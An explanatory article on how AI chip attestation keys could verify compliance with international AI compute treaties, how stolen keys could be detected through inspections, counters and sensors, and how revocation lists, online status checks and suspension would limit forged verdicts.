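# Revoking compromised AI chip attestation keys under an international treaty

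## What does an attestation key do in an AI treaty, and what is lost when one is stolen?

Several researchers have proposed treaties under which states would limit how they develop advanced artificial intelligence, for instance by capping the computation used to train a single model. Rival states would want to check each other's compliance without handing over their models, data and code. One proposal is to use the specialised processors that run large AI systems, many of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). Such a chip can send a distant party an attestation, which is a signed statement about the chip's identity and the software it runs. The party that checks the attestation, called the verifier, might be a treaty body or another state. The state that controls the chips is the holder state. Attestation depends on keeping the chip's signing key secret, because anyone who copies the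 key can sign false statements. The remedy is revocation, a lasting declaration that nobody may accept the key's certificate.

No treaty of this kind is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty hardware mechanisms, places the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. One proposal, from Haydn Belfield, is a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another, from Ramiah and colleagues, would cap the number of operations a chip can perform. Both depend on hardware that nobody has yet built to the standard a treaty would need. Ansari cites an estimate that developing on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take about four more years for enough chips to carry them.

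US-China diplomacy on AI has not yet produced an arrangement for either state's chips to report to the other. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected it to include an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release and a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) records no major breakthrough, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,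 tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the open disputes. A day after the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

### Keys, signatures and certificates

Attestation uses digital signatures, which also protect bank websites. A signature scheme has three procedures. The first generates a matching pair of numbers: a private key sk, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key pk, which anyone may have. The second uses the private key to compute a signature on a message m, σ = Sign(sk, m). The third, Verify(pk, m, σ), uses the public key to check whether the signature is valid. The scheme is secure if nobody without sk can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing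 many genuine ones.

Most of the trouble with stolen keys arises because none of Verify's three inputs describes the machine that computed the signature. If a GPU in a guarded data centre and a laptop sign the same message with the same key, they produce the same signature or, in schemes that add randomness, equally valid ones.

A public key is a long number, and a verifier that receives one cannot tell from the number alone whose it is. A certificate is a signed record that ties a public key to a particular chip or group of chips, and the body that issues it is called a certificate authority. The authority signs with its own key, which needs a certificate too, so certificates form a chain. The chain ends in a root certificate, which the top authority signs for itself and which verifiers accept because they already hold a trusted copy.

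### NVIDIA's chain of five certificates

NVIDIA's H100 GPU comes with such a chain, as part of a feature called confidential computing. Its purpose is commercial: cloud customers want assurance that the operator of the machine cannot read or alter their data. NVIDIA has published few details, so the best public account is a reconstruction from outside. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, intercepted the relevant functions in NVIDIA's software on an H100 system and extracted the certificates and attestation reports. They found five certificates, from the top down:

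| Certificate | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's root authority, for itself | Its own stored copy |
| Model | The root authority | The GPU's driver software |
| Provisioner | The model-level authority | The GPU's driver software |
| Device identity | The provisioner authority | The GPU |
| Attestation | The GPU, with its device identity key | The GPU |

The bottom two rows correspond to two private keys in the chip. NVIDIA burns the device identity key into fuses during manufacture. It is unique to the chip, nobody can change it afterwards, and it signs the attestation certificate. The attestation key signs the reports sent to verifiers. The GPU derives this key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of the firmware it has loaded, so the key changes if that firmware changes. Firmware is the low-level software that runs the device, and a measurement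 is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of code.

### One verdict, from chip to verifier

Today's NVIDIA report establishes that a GPU is genuine and runs known firmware. A treaty would need more than that, namely a compliance verdict: an attested statement that the chip's workload did or did not keep to the rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not gone through peer review, sketch how a chip might produce one. (They call the result a "workload certificate", which is not a certificate in the sense of the table above.)

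Suppose the rule caps the number of operations in a training run. The operator loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference, and where in memory the model weights and data will sit. System software on the cluster then checks the declaration against what the code does, such as how it moves data, and records the result and the amount of computation used. A chip signs that record. Because an operator might discard an unfavorable record, Baker and colleagues also propose that chips keep a protected count of the records they have produced.

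Nobody has combined this scheme with NVIDIA's certificate chain, but it is easy to imagine how the two would work together. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip includes it in what it signs, so that an old answer cannot pass for a new one. The verifier collects the certificates and replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It checks each signature in the chain and checks with an online NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. If these checks pass, it uses the public key from the attestation certificate to check the signature on the report. It then compares the report's 64 measurement records with signed reference values that NVIDIA supplies for each version of the driver and firmware. The verifier has reason to read the verdict only if the records match.

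The verifier's belief in the verdict then rests on several inferences. The signature is valid, so someone used this key. Only this chip holds the key, so this chip used it. The chip was running the approved software, so the verdict came from that software, and the software reports honestly. The first inference has strong mathematical support, but the second depends on the physical security of a chip in somebody else's building.

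### What a thief gains

If the second link fails, the later ones fail too. Someone with a copied attestation key can write any verdict, fill the 64 records with the expected reference values, add the verifier's fresh nonce and sign it all on an ordinary computer, and the result will pass every check described above. No genuine chip needs to be involved, and if there is one, it may be running something else.

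The damage depends on which of the two keys is stolen. A copied attestation key works for only one chip with one version of its firmware. With the device identity key, the thief can generate new attestation keys and sign certificates for them, claiming whatever firmware the verifier expects. This follows from the key structure that Gu and colleagues describe, though they did not set out to study key theft. A firmware update would retire the stolen attestation key, but the device identity key is fused into the chip and stays the same for the chip's life.

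Under a treaty, the most likely thief of an attestation key is the state that holds the chip, since it has physical access and may have activity to hide, whereas a chip's owner in a cloud has little reason to attack it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss using attestation to show where a chip is. The chip answers signed queries from servers around the world, and the delay of each answer limits how far away the chip can be. They call protection of the private key the main security issue in this scheme, because an extracted key would let other chips impersonate the original. A holder state could leave a cheap computer in the declared data centre to answer every query and move the real GPU to an undeclared building.

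Verifiers can still gather other evidence about that building after the theft. Baker and colleagues count on-chip attestation as one of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside network taps, sensors for quantities such as power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A treaty that used several of these layers would lose one source of evidence. The real chip may go on signing truthful verdicts with the stolen key, but the verifier cannot tell them from forgeries, so it learns nothing from either.

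### One chip, one design, one issuing authority

"A stolen key" can mean three rather different events, and they differ enormously in scale.

The smallest is the theft of one chip's key. An attacker opens the package and probes the circuits, say, or infers the key from tiny variations in power consumption while the chip computes. If every chip has its own key, the thief has gained an alibi for one chip. A verifier that adds up chip-hours will not believe that one GPU worked more than 24 hours in a day, so hiding a thousand GPUs takes a thousand stolen keys. The rules that Baker and colleagues have in mind concern the use of thousands of chips for months, and against that background a single theft is a minor matter. (It stops being minor when many chips share a key, as some makers have arranged.)

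A design flaw is worse because the same attack can be repeated on other chips. If the weakness is in the circuit that guards the key, or in start-up code permanently fixed in the chip, anyone who knows the attack can use it on other chips with the same design. Ansari cites Intel's SGX, a protected area inside processors in which researchers repeatedly found serious vulnerabilities. Software updates can fix some of these, but they cannot rewrite read-only start-up code. Baker and colleagues give a sense of what replacing the chips would cost: by one estimate, NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and that many new ones at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The flaw may also be deliberate. Ansari considers a backdoor that a state plants during design, packaging or manufacture a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips, because it spreads through an entire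 production run.

A thief can steal an issuing authority's key without touching a chip. In NVIDIA's certificate chain, a thief with the provisioner's private key could generate private keys for GPUs that never existed and sign device identity certificates for them. With the root key, the thief could also create the intermediate authorities. A separate register of manufactured chips would expose certificates for invented GPUs, but not a second certificate issued in the name of a listed chip. An authority could also abuse its own key. Baker and colleagues raise this risk for the case in which the verifier distrusts the chip's designer, who can normally sign firmware updates, and conclude that secure key revocation appears necessary there. A treaty between the United States and China would start from that case, since each side would have to rely on chips that the other side's companies designed.

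### How well do present chips guard their keys?

Published assessments of chip security are pessimistic. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 has the required kind of private key, but that it is unclear how well NVIDIA has secured it. They think existing chips are likely insecure, because the chips do not seem to have been tested extremely rigorously and because they assume the adversary is a leading state with physical access and possibly billions of dollars to spend on evasion. They estimate that more secure chips would take at least two years.

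Baker and colleagues similarly doubt that the protections in today's AI chips, or in the next generation, would withstand a determined attacker, though they allow that the existing ones might turn out to be good enough. They note that outside experts rarely get to attack a chip before its release, and that leading AI chips lack a dedicated security module and instead handle security on a processor that also has other duties. Buyers want fast chips, and security features can slow them down. The industry's track record is mixed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component, but public methods for breaking into iPhones now work only on phones with years-old software.

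Gu and colleagues give a more specific reason for doubt. Their threat model for NVIDIA's system covers an attacker who controls the host computer, tampers with traffic to the GPU or pulls the card out of its slot. It excludes opening the chip package to probe the interior, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That limit seems reasonable for a cloud customer, but a state that owns many thousands of GPUs can afford to destroy some while learning how to probe them.

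These assessments are not fully independent, because Ansari, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart all draw on the same few earlier hardware proposals. None of them tried to extract a key from an AI chip. They give good reasons not to assume that the keys are safe, but they don't show that an attacker can extract the key from a given chip at a given price.

Ansari proposes a lower standard than tamper-proof hardware. He considers remote attestation a near-term prospect where it builds on commercial products, but thinks it still needs research where it must withstand a state with physical access. He sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial firms will mostly look for flaws in software and licensing logic, which known techniques can address. Well-resourced non-state groups can buy equipment for power analysis, or for "glitching", which means disturbing a chip's voltage until it makes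 a mistake the attacker can use. States can take chips apart and edit their circuits with ion beams, and no affordable chip will stop them, but doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive. The hardware therefore has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two groups, and for states it has to be tamper-evident, so that an attack leaves traces for inspectors to find. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relies on accounting and inspection and cannot make diversion physically impossible. Baker and colleagues ask for much the same minimum: a key that the holder cannot read or overwrite without leaving evidence, with random inspections to look for it.

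This seems right as a standard for hardware in general, and it is certainly more attainable than the alternative, but it suits keys less well than, say, a counter of operations. An altered counter stays in the chip, where an inspector can find it, whereas a thief can use a copied key from the day of the theft, while the evidence sits in a package that nobody may open for months. The argument from cost also assumes that each chip has to be attacked separately, which is not true of attacks that use a design flaw or an issuing authority's key. And some of the methods Ansari lists, including power analysis, can work from outside the package and may leave no marks.

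## How would anyone find out that a key has been extracted?

Nobody can revoke a stolen key until somebody notices the theft. In commercial use, the chip's owner usually wants to help detect it, because a cloud company loses customers if a thief can imitate its machines. A holder state that has stolen its own chip's key wants the theft to go unnoticed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) treats the chip owner as a "covert adversary", a party that will break the rules only if it can still appear to keep them. A stolen key is of little use to such an owner once the verifier knows about it, so the owner will put as much effort into hiding the theft as into carrying it out.

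Chip makers have designed for commercial use. In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from server processors with cheap equipment. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both class such physical attacks as out of scope. According to SC Media, the stolen keys could also undermine confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs.

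Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected. An employee of the blockchain company Ritual explains in the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that Intel is developing one remedy, a signed statement from the operator that a given processor is in its custody. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are protected areas in processors, such as Intel's SGX.) Such a statement would reassure a bank that rents servers, but not a treaty verifier, which already knows who has custody of the chip and worries that this party will extract the key.

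Intel and AMD heard about the October 2025 extraction because the researchers reported it to them. A state that found the same weakness would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

### Why the signature gives nothing away

The thief and the chip run the same Sign procedure with the same key, so their signatures on any given message have the same probability distribution. Any test a verifier applied would therefore be equally likely to flag the thief's signature or the chip's as forged. *A Context-Aware Information-Based Clone Node Attack Detection Scheme in Internet of Things* (2021) defines the cryptographic term "total break" as the ability to forge any signature on any message.

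The forum post makes the same point about commercial hosting: without a statement of custody, nobody can tell whether an attestation came from a hosting company's server or an attacker's garage. The verifier has to rely on what the messages contain, how someone uses the key, and evidence from outside the attestation system.

### Mistakes a forger can make

A careless forger might reveal the extraction by signing something impossible. In one of the 2025 demonstrations, according to the forum post, the researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical software measurements, and Intel's standard verification still gave it the highest rating. Comparing the measurements with the reference values would have exposed the forgery. A verifier can also reject a verdict that reports more operations than the chip could have performed in the time, but a careful forger will pass both checks.

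The verifier might instead notice that one key is being used in two places. In the location scheme that Scher and Thiergart discuss, servers time a chip's answers. Suppose two servers 2,000 km apart query the same key at the same moment, and each gets an answer within a millisecond. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, there and back, so each answer came from within 150 km of its server, and a single chip cannot have given both. The owner can avoid being caught this way by using the key in only one place at a time, for instance by never letting a relocated GPU sign.

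Counting how often each key appears is a cruder version of the same idea. *Replication Attack Mitigations for Static and Mobile WSN* (2011) describes a scheme for wireless sensor networks in which every device reports the keys it uses and a base station flags any key used suspiciously often. The scheme produces many false alarms, misses many clones, and relies on devices that may send false reports.

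Counters are more promising, and there is some practical experience with them. Many of the small security keys that people use to log in to websites include a counter that rises with every signature, and the website stores the last value it saw. Suppose the counter stands at 500 when a thief clones the device. The thief logs in with 501, and the website stores 501. When the real owner then logs in, also with 501, the website detects a problem because the number has not risen. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard for these devices, lists a clone, a malfunction and messages processed out of order as possible explanations, and adds that a mismatch does not show which device is the clone.

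ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023), a blog post on the same standard, is sceptical that counters help. They work only if the thief cannot tell exactly when the real device signs. The blogger had never heard of a counter catching an attack, and the websites that did check counters treated a mismatch as a transient error. The first objection is the serious one for a treaty, because a holder state controls both the chip and the copy. It can divide the counter values between them or stop the real chip from signing.

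A record inside the chip would be harder to evade. Baker and colleagues suggest that a chip could store the workload records it has signed, not just a count of them. With only a count, the owner could run dummy jobs until the totals matched. But a verdict forged on another computer would be missing from the chip's store, so an inspector could find it by comparing the store with what the verifier received. The inspector would have to visit the chip, and the check fails if the attack that exposed the key also let the owner rewrite the store. Messaging apps face a similar limit. *Defending Against Attack on the Cloned* (2024) describes an earlier scheme in which devices sign their past messages to expose a clone, but users still need a separate channel to discover that someone has stolen their long-term keys.

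### Leaks, informants and electricity meters

Theft is easiest to prove when the key itself turns up on a public website or with a seller. The verifier can compute the public key from the private one and compare it with the certificate, and a match proves the theft. A treaty body would need to search for leaked keys itself. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (2023) searched public software packages for private keys left inside them, then searched the internet for machines that still used those keys. It found 275,269 machines relying on 740 leaked keys, up from 243,419 machines and 535 keys earlier in the study period. Such searches would mostly catch criminals and corrupt employees, because a state has no reason to publish keys it stole from its own chips unless it wants them revoked.

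Employees might also reveal the extraction. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, which suggests how many people might know about a large forbidden training run. Far fewer need to know about a key extraction, and Baker and colleagues concede that a violator could use a small, well-vetted group under surveillance. The Ritual employee says a physical attack inside a well-guarded commercial data centre is "loud", because the attacker has to get equipment past guards and many people find out. In a state's own data centre, the guards work for the attacker. The post also describes a less conspicuous route, which it calls speculative: if chip makers keep copies of the keys they install, a government could order a maker under its jurisdiction to hand them over and forbid it to tell anyone, which would leave no mark on any chip.

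National intelligence agencies can look for thefts without the holder state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own work. However, other states find such evidence hard to check, which matters for the standard of proof.

The remaining signals come from instruments that do not depend on the chip's key. If a cheap computer is signing for a GPU that is no longer in the building, an electricity meter should show several hundred watts less than expected. Something is also wrong if the verdicts describe light use while the meter shows chips running at full load. Network records could serve the same purpose. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording an AI cluster's traffic as raw evidence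 of what it computed, without a processor that both sides have to trust.

A conflict of this kind shows that a verdict is false or a sensor is faulty, but it doesn't show that anyone has stolen a key, because a software fault or a falsely declared workload could produce the same discrepancy. The sensors are also imprecise. Baker and colleagues think external sensors suit situations in which a small undeclared share of computing is not a major concern. A few dozen stolen keys in a cluster of 10,000 chips could easily fall within the margin of error.

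### The isolation test

An inspector can get much stronger evidence by taking the chip away and watching whether its key goes on signing. The test would go roughly like this:

1. The verifier picks a chip at random, and the inspector confirms its serial number on site.
2. The inspector connects to the chip directly, sends it a nonce and checks the signature. This establishes which key the chip holds.
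3. The inspector cuts the chip's power and all its connections, and keeps it in sight or in a shielded container.
4. The verifier, from its own offices, sends fresh nonces to the address where the chip normally answers, and watches all incoming verdicts for the chip's key.
5. If a valid signature on one of the fresh nonces arrives, someone else has the key.

A valid signature in the last step is almost conclusive evidence that the key has been copied. The nonce was created after the chip lost power, so the chip cannot have signed it, and the signature cannot be an old one that somebody saved. Forging a signature without the private key is infeasible. The only other explanation is a mistake in the procedure, such as missing a hidden battery and radio that kept the chip in contact. Unlike a counter mismatch, the result also shows which signer is the impostor, because the inspector has the real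 chip.

The thief may hold the device identity key or the provisioner's key, so the verifier must watch for more than one key and look for any other certificate that descends from the chip's identity or carries its serial number.

If nothing arrives, the verifier learns much less. *Personal Marks and Community Certificates* (2011), on cloned smartphones, assumes that the thief can switch a clone off whenever that helps avoid detection. A holder state can do this even more easily, because it sees the inspector unplug the chip and can tell whoever runs the copy to stop. The test works best on a thief who is not the owner, such as a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group that doesn't know about the inspection. It may also catch a state whose forging is automated and whose staff are slow to react.

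Testing without warning could help. Sealed switches might disconnect chips at random moments without a visible inspector, but a careful owner could program the device holding the copied key to sign only while the real chip responds. No version of the test can find a stolen key that nobody is using. A state might extract a thousand keys, store them, and leave every chip working normally until it wants to cheat.

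A physical examination can sometimes reveal that a key was extracted, even if nobody has used the copy. Shavit argues that most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from later inspection, especially if the packaging shows tampering. He would let inspectors examine chips on site or, since the servers that hold them are easy to remove, at a neutral location. It makes sense to check the chip and its packaging on the same visit, though some attacks leave the packaging intact.

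### How many chips must inspectors check?

Inspectors cannot isolate every chip, so they have to sample. Let f be the fraction of chips that are compromised and n the number of random checks. One check misses with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one compromised chip is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of chips compromised | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
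|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | about 3 million |

The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The last row may not meet this condition. For example, in a fleet of exactly one million chips with one stolen key, inspectors who never checked the same chip twice would need 950,000 checks.

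Shavit assumes that one inspector can examine at least 1,000 chips a year, so the 300 checks in the top row would take one person less than four months. That row also describes the sort of cheating that would matter most under a treaty. With one key per chip, a state that hides a training run on 5,000 of its 500,000 chips has compromised 1 in 100 of its keys.

Shavit uses a similar calculation to find how many inspections would expose a forbidden training run. He replaces f with the share of chips that the run would need, multiplied by the chance that such a chip has saved a trace of the run. To catch a run of about 10²⁵ operations with 90% probability within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine 771 chips a year in a fleet of 100,000 H100s, and about 77,000 in a fleet of ten million. For a run 13 times larger, they would have to examine only 60 chips a year in the smaller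 fleet and about 6,000 in the larger. He estimates that a worldwide fleet of ten million faster chips would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

These figures are optimistic for stolen keys, because the formula holds only if every check of a compromised chip detects the compromise. If the isolation test succeeds only one time in ten, because the forger usually stops sending attestations in time, the effective fraction is f/10. For a fleet with 1 in 100 chips compromised, the chance that 300 checks find anything then drops from 95% to 26%. If nobody is using the stolen keys and the theft left no physical trace, the chance is zero regardless of the number of checks.

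### Which thefts would come to light?

The operators of a revocation system should learn of weaknesses that independent researchers find, because researchers publish. They should also learn of keys that somebody leaks or sells, and of many thefts by outsiders, who have to use the key without knowing what the real chip is doing. They have a good chance of catching the holder state once it has used stolen keys on thousands of chips for months. By then inspectors have done several rounds of sampling, and the electricity and network records have had time to diverge from the verdicts.

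The verifier will probably not find out about a state that steals a handful of keys and uses them carefully. That may be tolerable under rules written for thousands of chips. A state is more dangerous if it has found a flaw in a whole chip design, or obtained an issuing authority's key, and is holding it in reserve. Until the state acts, there may be no forged verdicts to notice and no tampered chips to sample. Once it starts, it can forge verdicts for a large part of its fleet at once, and the verifier's warning time depends on the next inspections and sensor readings.

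## How does a revocation take effect, and what happens to earlier verdicts?

A stolen key still works after the theft is known, so revocation requires each verifier to stop accepting the key's certificate once it receives the authority's declaration. The internet has two standard ways to deliver the declaration, a published list and an online query. Intel publishes lists for its server processors, and NVIDIA runs a query service for its GPUs.

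### The revocation list

A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed, dated list of the certificates that an authority has revoked. Cooper (2008), in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, sets out the internet's format. Every certificate has a serial number that is unique to it among its issuer's certificates, and the authority revokes a certificate by putting that number on the list. A list for AI chips might look like this, with invented values:

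| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Chip authority A | Identifies the authority behind the list |
| List number | 1,204 | Rises with each list, so a verifier can tell which of two lists is newer |
| Issue date | 1 March | Start of the list's life |
| Next update | 8 March | Latest date for the next list |
| Serial number | 5501 | Identifies the revoked certificate |
| Revocation date | 28 February | Day on which the authority processed the revocation |
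| Reason code | Key compromise | Explains the revocation |
| Signature | (a long number) | Covers everything above |

The verifier downloads the revocation list and checks the authority's signature and that today's date falls between the issue date and the next update. It then searches the list for the serial number of each certificate in the chip's chain and rejects the attestation if any of them appears. For a chip like the H100, the authority would revoke the device identity certificate, because the chip issues the attestation certificate below it and nobody would rely on a suspect chip to revoke its own key.

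Anyone can deliver the list, even the holder state whose data centre is being inspected, because deleting an entry would invalidate the signature. The holder state can still withhold the new list and hand over last week's, which also has a valid signature. The next-update date limits how long this works, since a verifier with the list above knows on 9 March that a newer one must exist.

Cooper defines ten reason codes. "Key compromise" covers the theft of one chip's key, and "CA compromise" covers the theft of an issuing authority's key. Others cover routine events, such as replacing an old certificate. An authority can also publish a "delta" list containing only the changes since an earlier full list. Deltas save bandwidth, but according to Microsoft's *Online Responder Installation, Configuration, and Troubleshooting Guide* they add cost and complexity, and a revocation still has to wait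 for the next publication.

### The online query

An online status check avoids the wait. Santesson, Myers and colleagues (2013), in *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol*, define the usual method, known as OCSP. NVIDIA has offered such a service for H100 device certificates since July 2023, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. A check goes like this:

1. The verifier sends the certificate's serial number, hashes that identify the issuer, and normally a fresh nonce.
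2. The server looks up the certificate and answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer includes the time of the status and the time by which newer information will exist. For a revoked certificate, it also includes the revocation time and, optionally, the reason.
3. The server signs the answer.
4. The verifier checks that the answer concerns the right certificate, that an authorised server signed it, that the nonce matches and that the status is recent.

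The sample answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours. Without a nonce, someone who controls the network could record a "good" answer in the morning and replay it in the evening, after NVIDIA has revoked the certificate. NVIDIA's software includes the nonce by default, but NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK APIs* describes a setting that turns it off.

The verification software reports whether the certificate is valid, expired, invalid or revoked, whether the nonce matched, and the reason for any revocation (NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* has the full list). If NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in a GPU's chain, its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the GPU and get a replacement.

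The server's own signing key becomes a new target, because a thief who had it could sign a "good" response for every stolen chip key. The OCSP standard lets an authority mark the server's certificate so that verifiers don't check whether it has been revoked, and Santesson and colleagues suggest giving such a certificate a very short life. The server certificate in NVIDIA's sample has this mark and is valid for three years, from October 2023 to October 2026.

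Servers can also give wrong answers by accident. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has a record of a case at the certificate authority IdenTrust, where a fault in copying data to a cloud service made 326 certificates appear revoked. The server gave 4,257 wrong answers over 20 hours, against some 76 million correct ones. That error rate is tiny for websites, but a treaty body that received such an answer about a rival's chips might take it for evidence of cheating. The body would be wise to compare any "revoked" answer with a published list before acting on it.

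Some data centres have no internet connection, but even the version of the verification software that runs on site queries NVIDIA's status service. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product for isolated sites, Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of status answers and reference values on the premises. A treaty verifier working inside a secret data centre would need something similar, but it would lose the protection of the nonce, because an answer prepared in advance cannot contain a number that the verifier has not yet chosen. It would have to rely on expiry dates alone, as with a list. Using Trust Outpost would also require an agreement with NVIDIA.

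### Suspension

A suspended certificate goes on the same list as the revoked ones, with the reason code "certificate hold". According to Red Hat's *Revoking certificates and issuing CRLs*, verifiers treat the certificate as revoked, but the authority may later lift the hold and make it valid again. In the online protocol, the server returns "revoked" for both suspended and revoked certificates, and the verifier can distinguish them only by the reason code.

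NVIDIA's software already makes this distinction. It warns when the reason for a revocation is a hold. By default it does not accept held certificates, but an operator can choose to accept them for the signed files of reference values only. The standard also allows a server to report that a serial number the authority never issued has been on hold since 1 January 1970. A treaty verifier that treated every hold as a suspension would therefore mistake an invented chip for a real one under investigation.

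Suspension suits a treaty because early evidence of key theft is often ambiguous. If a chip's verdicts don't match electricity meter readings, the authority can suspend its certificate that day, and the verifier can set the verdicts aside without deciding whether they are true. The chip keeps working and signing verdicts, which the verifier stores. If the investigation clears the chip, the verifier accepts the stored verdicts. If it confirms the theft, the authority changes the revocation reason to key compromise, and nobody has relied on a forged verdict since the suspension.

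In addition to following the standard procedure, the treaty body would need to archive every revocation list. When an authority lifts a hold on a certificate, the entry disappears from later full lists, so the current list does not show that the certificate was ever suspended. Without the archive, the treaty body would be unable to reconstruct years later why it set certain verdicts aside.

### How long do forgeries pass?

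Between the theft and the moment when the last verifier stops accepting the key, the thief can forge verdicts that pass. The length of this exposure window is

W = T_detect + T_decide + T_publish + T_cache.

T_detect is the time from the theft until somebody notices it, T_decide is the time until the authority decides to revoke, and T_publish is the time until the new list or status is available. T_cache is the longest a verifier may keep using information it fetched before the new list or status became available.

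Suppose inspectors check 300 chips every quarter and discover a theft at the next round, 90 days after it happens. The authority takes 14 days to weigh the evidence and one day to publish the revocation, and verifiers may keep using an old list for another seven days. The time from the theft until all verifiers apply the revocation is then 90 + 14 + 1 + 7 = 112 days. If the holder state forges verdicts for 5,000 GPUs during this time, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the state can complete about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is twice the size of the smaller training run for which Shavit calculated inspection rates.

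The effect of shortening each delay is easy to work out:

| Change | Window |
|---|---|
| None | 112 days |
| Status answers expire after one day instead of seven | 106 days |
| The authority also suspends the certificate within two days | 94 days |
| Inspectors also come every month | 34 days |

The standards for lists and queries mostly shorten the last two terms, which make up only eight of the 112 days in this example, so frequent inspection matters far more. Detection could also take longer than the example assumes, because an inspection round can miss the theft altogether. For a leaked key, however, detection may take only hours, in which case a week-long cache accounts for most of the window.

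T_cache can also delay emergency revocations. An authority may publish a list ahead of schedule, and surely would in an emergency, but a verifier that fetches a new list only when the old one expires will not see the emergency list until then. If lists are valid for seven days, publishing within the hour helps only the verifiers that check for updates more often than they have to.

### Intel's revocation of November 2025

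The TEE.fail researchers, who had extracted keys from server processors, publicly demonstrated forged attestations on 28 October 2025. They had built a bot that produced the forgeries on request with a genuine Intel key. Intel notified customers that it was updating its revocation lists and asked verifiers to make sure their copies dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. A verifier with an updated list should reject the bot's forgeries.

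The lists were refreshed twelve days after the demonstration. Detection took no time, because the researchers had announced the attack themselves and the bot gave a sample of its signatures to anyone who asked. A treaty authority would not have that advantage in a disputed case, so it would probably take longer than twelve days.

Intel also warned that the sample verification tool the researchers had distributed with the bot would go on passing the forgeries. The tool checked against its own saved copy of the revocation list, which nobody had refreshed since the revocation. According to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*, NVIDIA's software guards against this by discarding a cached answer at the operator's chosen time limit or the answer's own next-update time, whichever is earlier. A treaty should require the same of every verifier, because one state with a stale list could go on certifying a rival's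 compliance after the others had stopped.

The new lists cover the key that the bot used. If other people have extracted keys by the same method, those keys still pass. In its notice, Intel asks anyone who suspects that a genuine key is being misused to report it.

### When no fresh list arrives

Eventually, a verifier's revocation list will expire when the verifier cannot get a new one. The verifier can then reject attestations until the connection returns, or accept them on the assumption that the list has not changed.

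Chip makers' verification systems withhold approval when they cannot complete a check. According to the common section of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, NVIDIA's software aborts verification if the network keeps failing after several attempts. Intel (2026) describes a service that checks attestations for customers and passes GPU evidence to NVIDIA. This service issues no approval while NVIDIA's verification service is down. Similarly, under the OCSP standard, a verifier suspends acceptance of a certificate until it receives an answer, though it may fall back on a certificate revocation list (CRL).

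A verifier that accepted attestations when it could not check for revocation would let a thief keep using a stolen key by blocking the verifier's connection. Blocking may not even be necessary. Santesson and colleagues point out that OCSP error messages are unsigned, so anyone on the route can send a false "try later". The verifier would have no protection against a thief who also controlled the network, and a holder state controls the network around its own data centres.

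But rejecting when no answer arrives gives power to anyone who can interrupt the service. Every answer needs a fresh signature, which takes computing time, so an attacker can overload the server with queries. The operator can also withhold answers. NVIDIA announced that its attestation services would require access keys from 15 August 2025, citing reliability and security. If a treaty relied on such a service, a company in one state could stop another state's verifiers from getting any answer, without revoking a certificate.

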